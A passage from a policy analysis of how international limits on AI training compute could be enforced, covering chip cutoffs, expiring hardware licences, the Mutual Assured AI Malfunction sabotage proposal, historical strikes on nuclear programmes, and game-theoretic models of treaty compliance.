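| 5 | 0.70 million | 4 hours |

The calculation overstates what the violator could do, because no one has linked so many chips for a single run, and researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. But the chips would have to age many times faster to outweigh that rate of progress. If the stock shrank by 9 percent a year, it would take about 26 years to fall to 100,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

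A cutoff would matter more if dangerous models needed far larger runs. A run of 10^29 FLOP would take China's stock of chips about seven years. The 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI traced to companies, most of them American, could finish it in about six months if they could all work together. At that scale, a cutoff could therefore hold China back but would make little difference to the United States, even if suppliers were willing to impose one.

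Cutting off chipmaking tools takes effect more slowly than cutting off chips, but the effects last longer. Chip factories need spare parts and visits from the toolmakers' engineers, and American staff left several Chinese plants soon after the October 2022 rules. The book's draft treaty restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips because a factory can produce chips for many years. Its drafters particularly fear that a country will join the treaty, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw.

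### Does a cutoff push a rival to supply itself?

President Trump defended chip sales to China on 20 November 2026, saying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). China did something similar with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped the programme in the 1950s, but refused to hand over a prototype bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. China tested its own bomb in October 1964.

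American controls are only partly responsible for China's efforts in chips. Beijing set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and announced targets for self-sufficiency in 2015. But Chinese companies mostly kept buying foreign chips, which were better. Nvidia held about 95 percent of China's market for advanced chips before the United States tightened its controls, according to Reuters figures in Khaleej Times. The controls gave those companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and gave Huawei and SMIC customers they could not have won on quality.

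Once a country has invested in replacements, lifting the embargo does not undo the change. Chinese regulators approved some H200 imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips, reportedly in a ratio of 70 domestic to 30 foreign. Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 sales are not changing China's push for chip independence and may only meet its needs temporarily while its factories expand. They also warn that every extra American condition may shorten how long China depends on American chips.

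It is unclear how long that period will last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The first useful machines would still be far from matching ASML's output. A threat to cut China off might remain serious into the early 2030s and then weaken, though past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated Chinese chipmaking.

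Sales could also work as a reward. The book's draft treaty lets members buy chips and equipment from one another under monitoring, a provision meant to persuade countries to join. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. A country that already gets few American chips has little to lose from a ban, so an agreement that gave China reliable access would give Washington something to withhold again. But Beijing's caution about the H200 suggests it would not let itself become that dependent again. For Washington, each sale would also add to the stock of chips that China could keep using after a cutoff.

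### Licences that expire

Limits built into the hardware would get around the problem of existing stock by making each chip depend on continuing permission. In one version, called offline licensing, a secure part of the chip checks for a signed digital licence that covers a fixed period or number of operations. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner installs another. The chip needs no internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists offline licensing along with caps on the total operations a chip can perform and limits on which other chips it can connect to.

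Expiring licences, like sanctions that start automatically, would make a penalty more likely. The violator's computers would stop working unless the enforcing government renewed their licences, so that government could punish the violation without taking any action.

The licences would have to be short. A violator with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a monthly licence issued the day before the violation would let it finish. Weekly licences would stop it about a quarter of the way through. To keep the same chips below MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by expiry alone, the licences would have to expire every seven hours, and a late renewal could then cut off AI services for hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses them. A limit on how many chips can work together would work better for the lower ceiling.

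*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how soon anyone could use them. Regulators could already license computing on paper, but chips that enforce the licence themselves, built-in meters that count a chip's operations, and remote off-switches all still need research. Most of what is available today helps regulators monitor computing or keep records. Al Ramiah and colleagues also concede that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that modify hardware, are not ready to deploy.

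Location checks are the furthest along. Nvidia has developed software that can report which country some of its chips are in, but says the software cannot switch them off. According to Tang and Tran, early versions are accurate to within a few hundred miles and work only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In March 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on exported AI chips (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The 2025 bill that CSIS analysed did not require off-switches. CSIS adds that major changes to a chip usually take two to three years to design and validate, and that many data centres deliberately have no outside connection.

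New features would also appear only in new chips. The roughly 20 million leading AI chips already in use would need other controls, such as the inspectors and cameras in the MIRI draft, until their owners retired them.

### Keys held by both powers

If the United States issued all the licences, China would have to give its rival the power to switch off its AI industry, and the United States would face the same problem if China issued them. Joint keys are meant to avoid this. Each chip would accept a licence only if it carried the digital signatures of both governments, or of two out of three parties including a neutral one. Neither power could then exceed the limit on its own, and a violator would lose its next licence.

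Allies have shared control of weapons in this way. Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles from 1958 to 1963, and a British and an American officer each had to turn a key before a missile could be launched. But American personnel were on the base and had custody of the warheads. The United States and China would have to rely on the lock alone, inside a building that the other side controlled.

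The Soviet nuclear weapons left in Ukraine in 1991 are a closer match. Ukraine had the missiles on its territory, but Moscow had the launch codes. Western analysts thought Ukraine might have gained full control in a year or more if it had tried. It gave the weapons up in return for security assurances, money and reactor fuel. The codes left time to negotiate that bargain, but they would probably not have stopped a government with skilled engineers and physical possession of the weapons indefinitely. An enforcer would be in a weaker position with a data centre, because a violator might need control of its chips for only a few weeks.

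Countries that design their own chips can avoid foreign locks. Nvidia, Google and AMD are American, so Washington could put locks on the chips it exports to China, but China cannot put them on the chips these companies design for American data centres. Huawei's chips would carry an American lock only if Beijing agreed. To lock both countries' chips, the two governments would have to design the secure component together, inspect each other's production and trust that neither was making chips without it. CSIS reports that in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could reveal their location or be switched off remotely, which Nvidia denied. American officials would be at least as suspicious of a component that Chinese engineers had helped to design.

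Either government could also use a jointly held key against the other in other disputes. If China refused to renew American licences during a crisis over Taiwan, it could shut down much of the AI used in the American economy without any violation, and the United States could do the same to China. Both governments would therefore want a reserve of unlocked chips, which a compute limit is supposed to prevent.

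Placing each power's largest clusters in third countries would help, because the host government would control the building and the electricity. Both powers are moving the other way. China wants to rely on chips made at home, and Trump announced on 20 November that he would penalise companies that build data centres outside the United States.

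## Could sabotage or the threat of force stop a violator?

A country under embargo can still finish a prohibited run on chips it already owns. To stop the run, another government would have to damage the data centre, cut its power or spoil the training, or convince the violator's leaders that it was about to do so. Both treaty drafts include a protective-action article that allows such attacks as a last resort, but the fullest argument that threatening them could restrain a great power comes from a proposal that needs no treaty.

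### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on what a government would fear if a rival were about to build superintelligence. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either way, other powers would have strong reasons to wreck the project first. Under MAIM, each power expects its rivals to respond this way and so makes no open bid for dominance.

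The threats would escalate in steps. A government would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. It could then sabotage them covertly, so that training went badly for no obvious reason, and move on to open cyberattacks. If the rival still did not stop, the government could bomb its data centres. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down before the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other what would provoke each step, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that merely run consumer services. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a race. Eventually they might accept AI-assisted inspections.

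Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, its proponents wrote more cautiously that they "expect it will become the default regime". The cautious version seems more accurate, because neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, and an unspoken threat deters only a government that suspects it exists.

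The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. But MAD deters by threatening retaliation, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that MAIM therefore works even if the victim never learns who attacked it. In the earlier model of cheating, sabotage mainly lowers the violator's chance of finishing (s), whereas sanctions raise the penalty (C).

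Hendrycks and Khoja also think mutual sabotage might first push governments towards a treaty and then help enforce it. In their view, wary rivals would not accept a halt to AI development unless they could detect violations and stop them.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the argument into three steps and gives rough odds for each. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or force. If China did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that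 all three happen is therefore about 25 percent.

The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they help show what a treaty might change. Two governments that had signed a compute limit out of fear of superintelligence would already accept something like the first step. Even if that step were certain, the overall estimate would rise only to 36 percent, because it would still be uncertain whether anyone would attack and whether the victim would give way.

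### Knowing when to attack

A government has to be able to detect a project before it can threaten it. Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that intelligence agencies would struggle to judge how close a rival was to superintelligence. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and can't be photographed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Progress might also come too fast for agencies to interpret, or be spread over many laboratories. Spying could itself cause a crisis, since an agent who learns how advanced a rival's project is can also steal the results.

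Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project. If American agencies missed an important new design, they might do nothing until it was too late. Each government would also know the other was making these guesses, and a government that expected an attack might attack first.

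Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, not from MAIM itself. Governments would be afraid and poorly informed even if nobody had named their situation. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks dropping MAIM would remove the danger, but it doesn't help a government decide whether its evidence justifies an attack.

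A compute limit would improve the evidence, because inspectors would know where the registered chips were and whether those chips were training a model. It would be less help in deciding when force was justified. The MIRI ceiling is deliberately low, and developers have already passed it. If China started a run of 10^25 FLOP, it would clearly violate the limit but might produce nothing more capable than models already on sale, and few American presidents would bomb a nuclear power over that.

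MAIM's critics have a similar complaint about its trigger. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), one of the first replies to the proposal, came from three researchers at RAND, which advises the US government on defence. It questioned both the threat and its effects on stability. Michael Mazarr repeats several of these points in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, unevenly across different fields, so no single step would look like the one that gave a country control of the world.

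Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threshold is what they call an intelligence recursion, which governments should try to deter. In it, a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft, objected that such a process might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney finds even this threshold unclear, because companies can gradually hand research over to AI and enlarge their training runs, giving a rival no clear moment to intervene.

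Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat does not need a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since a rival might have had no reason to attack the grid in peacetime. Delaney's example is better. NATO has never published exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, but Russia would probably send more aircraft if it knew that no member would ever shoot one down.

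An agreement could set two limits. Passing the FLOP ceiling would bring economic penalties and a demand for inspection, while a much larger run, say 10^26 FLOP, would justify sabotage or force. Reserving attacks for the higher limit would make the threat more credible, but a violator would also know how far it could go before anyone attacked.

### Hitting enough chips

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a rival can sabotage modern AI projects because these projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings that give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. Most AI laboratories also have poor security, and protecting everything would take time and money that a country in a race could not spare.

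Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat, because he thinks neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That is a good argument against trying to destroy a great power's whole AI industry. But an enforcer acting early against a prohibited run might need to hit only the one or two sites where the violator had gathered enough linked chips.

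A violator could resume training on the chips that survive an attack. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s and is halfway through a 29-day run when an attack destroys half of them. If its engineers had saved a recent copy of the model, which is routine, the remaining chips would finish in another 29 days instead of 14 or 15, a delay of about two weeks. To stretch the run to a year, the enforcer would have to cut the violator to the roughly 8,000 usable chips calculated earlier, by destroying 92 of every 100 in the cluster and stopping the violator from using any other large site.

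A violator could also divide the work among many smaller sites, a technique called distributed training. Sites that are far apart exchange data more slowly, so engineers have to find ways for them to communicate less. Barnett notes that leading AI companies continue to publish research on making distributed training efficient. If 100,000 H100s were split evenly among 100 buildings, each building would draw around a megawatt, a tenth of what satellites can reliably detect. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for the traffic between sites, but he admits that a competent government might hide that traffic. A great power that owned its own cables could hide it more easily.

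Some of MAIM's critics want countries to make their computing harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each invest enough to avoid falling far behind. He would also disperse, hide and fortify data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whoever leads in AI. The strategy does not try to restrict the pace of AI development.

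These ideas might prevent a war, but they would make a compute limit harder to enforce. Mazarr's approach would scatter, and partly conceal, chips that would be gathered in declared sites under the MIRI draft, so a government could not fully adopt both.

Mutual sabotage, or MAIM, requires each country to leave itself somewhat exposed. Delaney lists what people who prefer MAIM to an American race might recommend, including that AI companies not build security strong enough to keep out the best-equipped foreign governments. Weaker security would let a rival see what was happening and intervene without bombs, but it would also make the models easier for other governments to steal. An American or Chinese leader would probably struggle to defend this in public.

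American stealth bombers and submarines could hit a Chinese data centre with conventional explosives, but China has few, if any, conventional weapons that can reach most of the United States. Its established intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, and if it launched one, American officers would have minutes to guess whether the warhead was nuclear. China would therefore probably rely on hackers and agents. In February 2024 the United States and several allies said that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. The group apparently wanted to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied the accusation. An American violator would face a real risk of sabotage, but China's threat to follow sabotage with strikes would be less believable than the same threat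 from the United States.

### Attacks on weaker countries' programmes

Governments have attacked other countries' weapons programmes several times, with mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to begin a determined weapons programme in secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found uranium enrichment work that Western intelligence had largely missed.

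Israel's attack on Syria had a clearer effect. In September 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and Syria never rebuilt it. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to claim that nothing important had happened and to avoid retaliating. Syria could not replace the reactor without foreign help, and all the important parts of the project were in one place.

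Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Engineers there spent months looking for faults in their equipment before outside researchers identified the software in 2010. Iran replaced the centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran then knew what to look for, so its attackers could not have used the same method again.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. The United States then dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs, most of them on an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain at Fordow. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the damage had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer say where it was keeping about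 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

By March 2026, Iran was again in conflict with the United States and had bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Governments evidently now regard data centres as targets, at least during a war.

An attack on a compute violator would have some advantages over attacks on nuclear sites. A government can hide uranium in a tunnel, but chips are useful for a large run only when they have power, cooling and fast connections. A wrecked data centre may also take months to replace, and Finke's fastest example took four months. But a great power would already have other data centres, whereas Syria had only one reactor. It would probably also expel any remaining inspectors, as Iran in effect did.

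### China's bomb

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking the nuclear programme of China, then a rising power, an episode that Hendrycks and colleagues mention in passing. President Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, have used declassified files to trace how his administration and Lyndon Johnson's responded.

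In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, to ask whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options from sabotage to bombing. That September American officials talked to Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, about landing commandos at the nuclear sites.

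Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. He thought a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, the United States might not find every important site, and China could rebuild within several years. On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, but would reconsider if the two countries were already at war. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who took it for granted that China would have a bomb. China tested one on 16 October.

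American intelligence had been wrong about the test's timing and the bomb's material. Analysts knew of the test site but had predicted in August that the test would probably not come before the end of the year. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese used uranium from an enrichment plant whose progress the Americans had underestimated. An attack on the plutonium reactor would have missed the material that went into the first bomb.

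In the early 1960s, China was poor, had no nuclear weapons and had fallen out with its only powerful ally. The United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but its leaders still decided that the risks of an attack outweighed the benefits. An attack on China or the United States would be far more dangerous today. The best reason to think leaders might attack anyway is that they might also see far more at stake. Robert Johnson argued, mostly correctly, that a Chinese bomb would change little, but nobody could confidently say that about superintelligence.

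The Soviet Union threatened the same programme five years later. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969, Soviet officials began hinting at an attack. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist who often passed on messages for the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper that an attack was possible. American officials said publicly that an escalation would concern them deeply.

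China took the Soviet hints of an attack seriously. Its prime minister, Zhou Enlai, met the Soviet premier at Beijing airport on 11 September, and in October China reopened border talks, as Moscow wanted. That month senior leaders left the capital in case of a surprise attack. But China held two more nuclear tests in late September and kept building weapons. The threat persuaded China to discuss the border, a small concession, but not to give up a weapons programme it considered vital. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow would have attacked.

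### A threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to deliberately start a nuclear war over a training run is hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy the country that made it. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, described a more believable threat in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government can do something that creates a risk of war neither side fully controls, and refuse to stop until the other gives way.

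In the model of cheating, a war would cost the violator 10,000, against a prize of 100, but a deliberate war seemed too unlikely to deter it. The risk of war through an accident or a panicked decision could be large enough. Suppose the rival moves its forces and begins disrupting power supplies, and each week of this confrontation carries a 2 percent chance of such a war. Over four weeks, the chance of war would be nearly 8 percent and the expected cost about 780. Even a 1 percent chance over the whole confrontation would cancel the prize.

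The enforcer bears the same risk. If it would also lose 10,000 in a war, it will wait four weeks only if it values stopping the run at more than 780. The side that cares more, or convinces the other that it does, has the advantage. A government that believed the run might kill everyone would accept a large risk of war. A violator that doubted its rival believed this, or had already decided that its rival would back down, might continue until something went wrong.

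The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the strongest evidence that the threat of force can make a nuclear power back down. The United States blockaded Cuba and prepared to invade, and after 13 days the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles. Some of the risk was outside anyone's control. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, according to later accounts by its crew, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships trying to force it to the surface.

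But in return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet missiles were also a long way from Soviet territory, the United States had overwhelming forces nearby, and American aircraft could watch ships carry the missiles away. A data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, by contrast, would be on the violator's own soil. The violator could stop a run during the crisis and resume it later on the same chips, unless inspectors returned or it gave up the hardware.

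Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think that threats over AI would be much less stable than nuclear deterrence was. Under MAD, neither side could gain by striking first, because the other would still be able to retaliate. Under MAIM, a government gains by attacking early, so each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". They predict a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim might see an attack on it as the start of something larger.

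Hendrycks and Khoja say that the comparison with MAD was only a teaching device, and that MAD survived even though its assumptions never fully held. They expect ideas about what is acceptable to change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also deny that the threat is aggressive, arguing that a country seeking total dominance has already acted aggressively. A treaty would strengthen this last point, since the violator would be breaking its own promise. But none of this removes the incentive to attack early, which a treaty violation discovered three weeks into a four-week run would create.

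Countries have attacked nuclear powers since 1945 without starting a nuclear war. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea, and both governments kept quiet about it to avoid a wider war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, struck each other's air bases in a four-day conflict. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, destroyed or damaged some long-range bombers deep inside Russia, which responded with non-nuclear missiles and drones.

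These cases make limited sabotage or even a single strike between the United States and China easier to imagine. They are weaker evidence that the threat would work beforehand, because Pakistan and India did not change their policies and Russia went on fighting. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that China would act if it feared losing everything, but he notes that Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might not believe the next one.

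### Delay and compliance

Sabotage can delay a project without the government's agreement, but the government complies only if its leaders decide to stop. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making an opponent give it up. He thought making an opponent give something up was harder than deterring him from acting in the first place. The opponent has to know what the other side wants and believe that the harm will continue if he refuses and end if he agrees.

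Covert sabotage meets none of these conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it can slow a training run even if the victim never learns who was responsible, but a victim that doesn't know it was attacked has not received a demand. Large runs often break down anyway, as Meta found with Llama 3, so engineers might blame faulty chips. Delaney suggests that a saboteur could achieve more by claiming to have tampered with a rival's models, whether or not it had, because the rival could then not trust them for military work. But the rival could still train again.

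Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also point out that the threat that a rival will destroy its AI project gives a government little reason to stop voluntarily, because it loses the project either way. Abecassis makes a similar objection. Iklé made the same complaint about remedies that merely restore the earlier balance, although a violator whose project is destroyed would also lose its hardware.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if the rival carries on. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and it might choose less dangerous methods of development if other states reserved their worst threats for fully automated research. If it fortified its sites and refused to talk, it would reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also do not expect a state to carry on whatever the consequences once it has seen how others respond. The cost of protection probably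 matters less for a great power than they suggest, because the United States and China can afford to guard a few sites heavily, and a four-week run leaves little time for the costs to add up.

The purpose of an open strike is clear, but the strike would provoke the nationalism that Pape found so important in the failure of sanctions. A Chinese leader who stopped a training run the day after American bombs fell would be admitting defeat in front of his own public, as would an American president in the same position. Backing down is easier when only the two governments know about the attack. That favours secret sabotage together with a private message, at least before anyone uses missiles. The Americans and Soviets handled the air war in Korea in a similar way.

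The violator must also believe that complying will end the attacks. China would find that hard to believe if the United States seemed likely to attack whether or not China complied. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the US government study how it could stop China from being first to achieve artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks), including through cyberattacks and preventive strikes on data centres. These options are meant to keep China from getting ahead, rather than to hold both countries to a common limit. If Beijing thought this was American policy, it would have less reason to place its chips in declared sites, where they would be easier to bomb. The same would apply to the United States if China made such plans against it. Mazarr's promise not to attack AI projects could help if it covered only projects that stayed within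 the limit.

An attack would also have to come before the training run ends, since bombing the data centre would not destroy copies of the finished model kept elsewhere. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few chips can run it, and that cluster might be anywhere in the violator's territory.

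## Could mutual interest hold the limits in place without coercion?

A self-enforcing agreement depends on each party deciding, year after year, that cheating would leave it worse off, rather than on sanctions, supply cutoffs or sabotage to stop a government that wants to exceed the limit. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had no other means of enforcement, and the ABM and INF treaties ended once one party preferred to be free of them. Game theory can help explain when such an agreement lasts.

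### A game that two governments play every year

Suppose the United States and China each decide every year whether to stay within a compute limit or exceed it. The numbers below show how good the year is for each government, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | China keeps the limit | China exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps the limit | 3 for each | 0 for the United States, 5 for China |
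| United States exceeds it | 5 for the United States, 0 for China | 1 for each |

If the two players face this choice only once, each does better by exceeding the limit whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both exceed the limit and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had complied.

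Repeating the game every year makes reciprocity possible. Each government can keep the limit as long as the other does, and race from then on if the other violates it. A cheater would then gain 2 in the first year (5 instead of 3) and lose 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3).

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the government cares about the future. Let d be the value it places today on a payoff of 1 next year. The later losses total 2d ÷ (1 − d), which is at least as large as the gain of 2 when d is 0.5 or more. So reciprocity can deter a government that values next year at least half as much as this one.

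That is an easy condition for most governments, but d also covers the chance that the game continues. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or expects a war over Taiwan, has less reason to protect an agreement that may not survive. Slow detection raises the minimum d to 0.71 if cheating goes unnoticed for two years, and to 0.79 if it goes unnoticed for three.

Retaliation also has to last more than a year to deter cheating. If the injured side raced for one year and then returned to the limit, cheating would always be worthwhile, because the violator would gain 2 immediately and lose 2 only later. Two years of racing would deter a government with a d of at least 0.62. But the injured side also gets 1 instead of 3 while it retaliates, so both sides would be tempted to return to the limit early, and a violator could count on that.

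An agreement with a known final year has a different weakness, because nobody can punish cheating in that year. Both governments would plan to cheat then, so they would have nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and so on back to the first year. Real governments rarely reason so far ahead, but Finke argues that developers who were confident a limit would expire on schedule could spend its last years preparing to race. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit, so that the limit does not lift automatically when the period ends.

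### When one round of cheating could win

In the basic game, a violator's advantage disappears as soon as the other side restarts. But superintelligence, or a model that could automate AI research, might give the violator an advantage that no restart could undo.

Let q be the chance that one year of cheating wins such an advantage, which gives the cheater 5 in every later year. If the cheating fails, both sides race and get 1 in each later year. On average, the cheater therefore gets 1 + 4q in each later year instead of 1, and reciprocity deters cheating only if d is at least 0.5 ÷ (1 − q).

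| Chance that one year of cheating wins a lasting advantage | Weight a government must put on next year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 percent | 0.56 |
| 25 percent | 0.67 |
| 40 percent | 0.83 |
| 50 percent or more | No weight is enough |

Most people who expect superintelligence think controlling it would be worth much more than one good year. If the prize were 20 a year instead of 5, reciprocity would fail for every government once the chance of winning passed about 11 percent. Above about 21 percent, the more a government cares about the future, the more reason it has to break the agreement, because patient governments value a permanent lead more.

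Better inspection helps less here than in the basic game, where catching a violation within days leaves the violator little time to benefit from an ordinary advantage before the other side responds. If a single training run might decide the contest, reciprocity alone would be too slow, and the parties would need the sabotage or cutoffs they had hoped to avoid.

### When the prize frightens the winner

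The calculation changes again if leaders think nobody could control the forbidden system. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 20 a year to its owner and nothing to its rival, but everyone loses 100 a year if one escapes control. If the chance of escape is c, the owner's expected gain is 20 − 120c a year. That falls below 3, the value of mutual restraint, when c exceeds about 14 percent. For a leader who put the loss at 1,000, the threshold would be less than 2 percent.

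With c at 20 percent, a government that built the system alone could expect −4 a year, so it would have no reason to cheat even if nobody punished it. But if its rival were building the system, the government could expect −20 by holding back, because it would face the same danger with no chance of winning. It could expect −12 by joining the race with an even chance of finishing first.

Both restraint and racing are therefore stable, and each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. With these numbers, a government would hold back as long as it believed there was less than about a 47 percent chance that its rival was secretly building. Inspections would then mainly reassure a government that is willing to hold back, and they would not have to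 remove all doubt.

Racing might also make an escape more likely, because hurried developers take less care. If a second competitor raised the chance of escape from 20 percent to more than about 27 percent, a government would do better to stay out of the race even while its rival went ahead. Its threat to restart would then not be credible, but its rival would have its own reasons to stop.

All of this depends on what leaders believe, and nobody can measure c. A president who put the chance of escape at 5 percent would expect 14 a year from the prize and would treat other countries' fears as an opportunity. Barnett expects disagreement about how risky a dangerous model would be to use. He thinks the incentive to build may be especially strong for models that automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious. A government might sincerely refuse to build superintelligence and still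 be tempted to build these models, which are the step before it.

A low limit, such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, makes this harder because it would prohibit many training runs that nobody fears, including repeats of runs that companies have already done. Leaders would see those runs as ordinary temptations, so the basic game would apply to them, and fear would support only the ban on much larger runs.

### Why most treaties are kept

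Most countries keep most of their treaties, but scholars disagree about how encouraging this is. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave the optimistic reading in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, do not constantly reconsider whether to comply, and generally feel obliged to keep their word. Governments usually fall short because of vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions were too costly to use often, and preferred to manage compliance by sharing information, helping countries that struggle, settling disputes and making governments explain themselves.

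This approach would suit many disputes over compute, such as an honest disagreement between the two governments about whether a new training method counts towards the FLOP ceiling. A permanent commission could settle that better than a threat. It would work much less well against planned cheating. The Soviet Union approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme before it signed the ban on them, and fifteen protests to its leaders did not end the programme.

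George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave a less optimistic explanation in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what countries would otherwise have done. Most treaties are shallow, so good compliance is expected even without much enforcement and proves little about management. Every country stands to gain more from a deeper agreement but is also more tempted to cheat, so the agreement needs harsher punishment.

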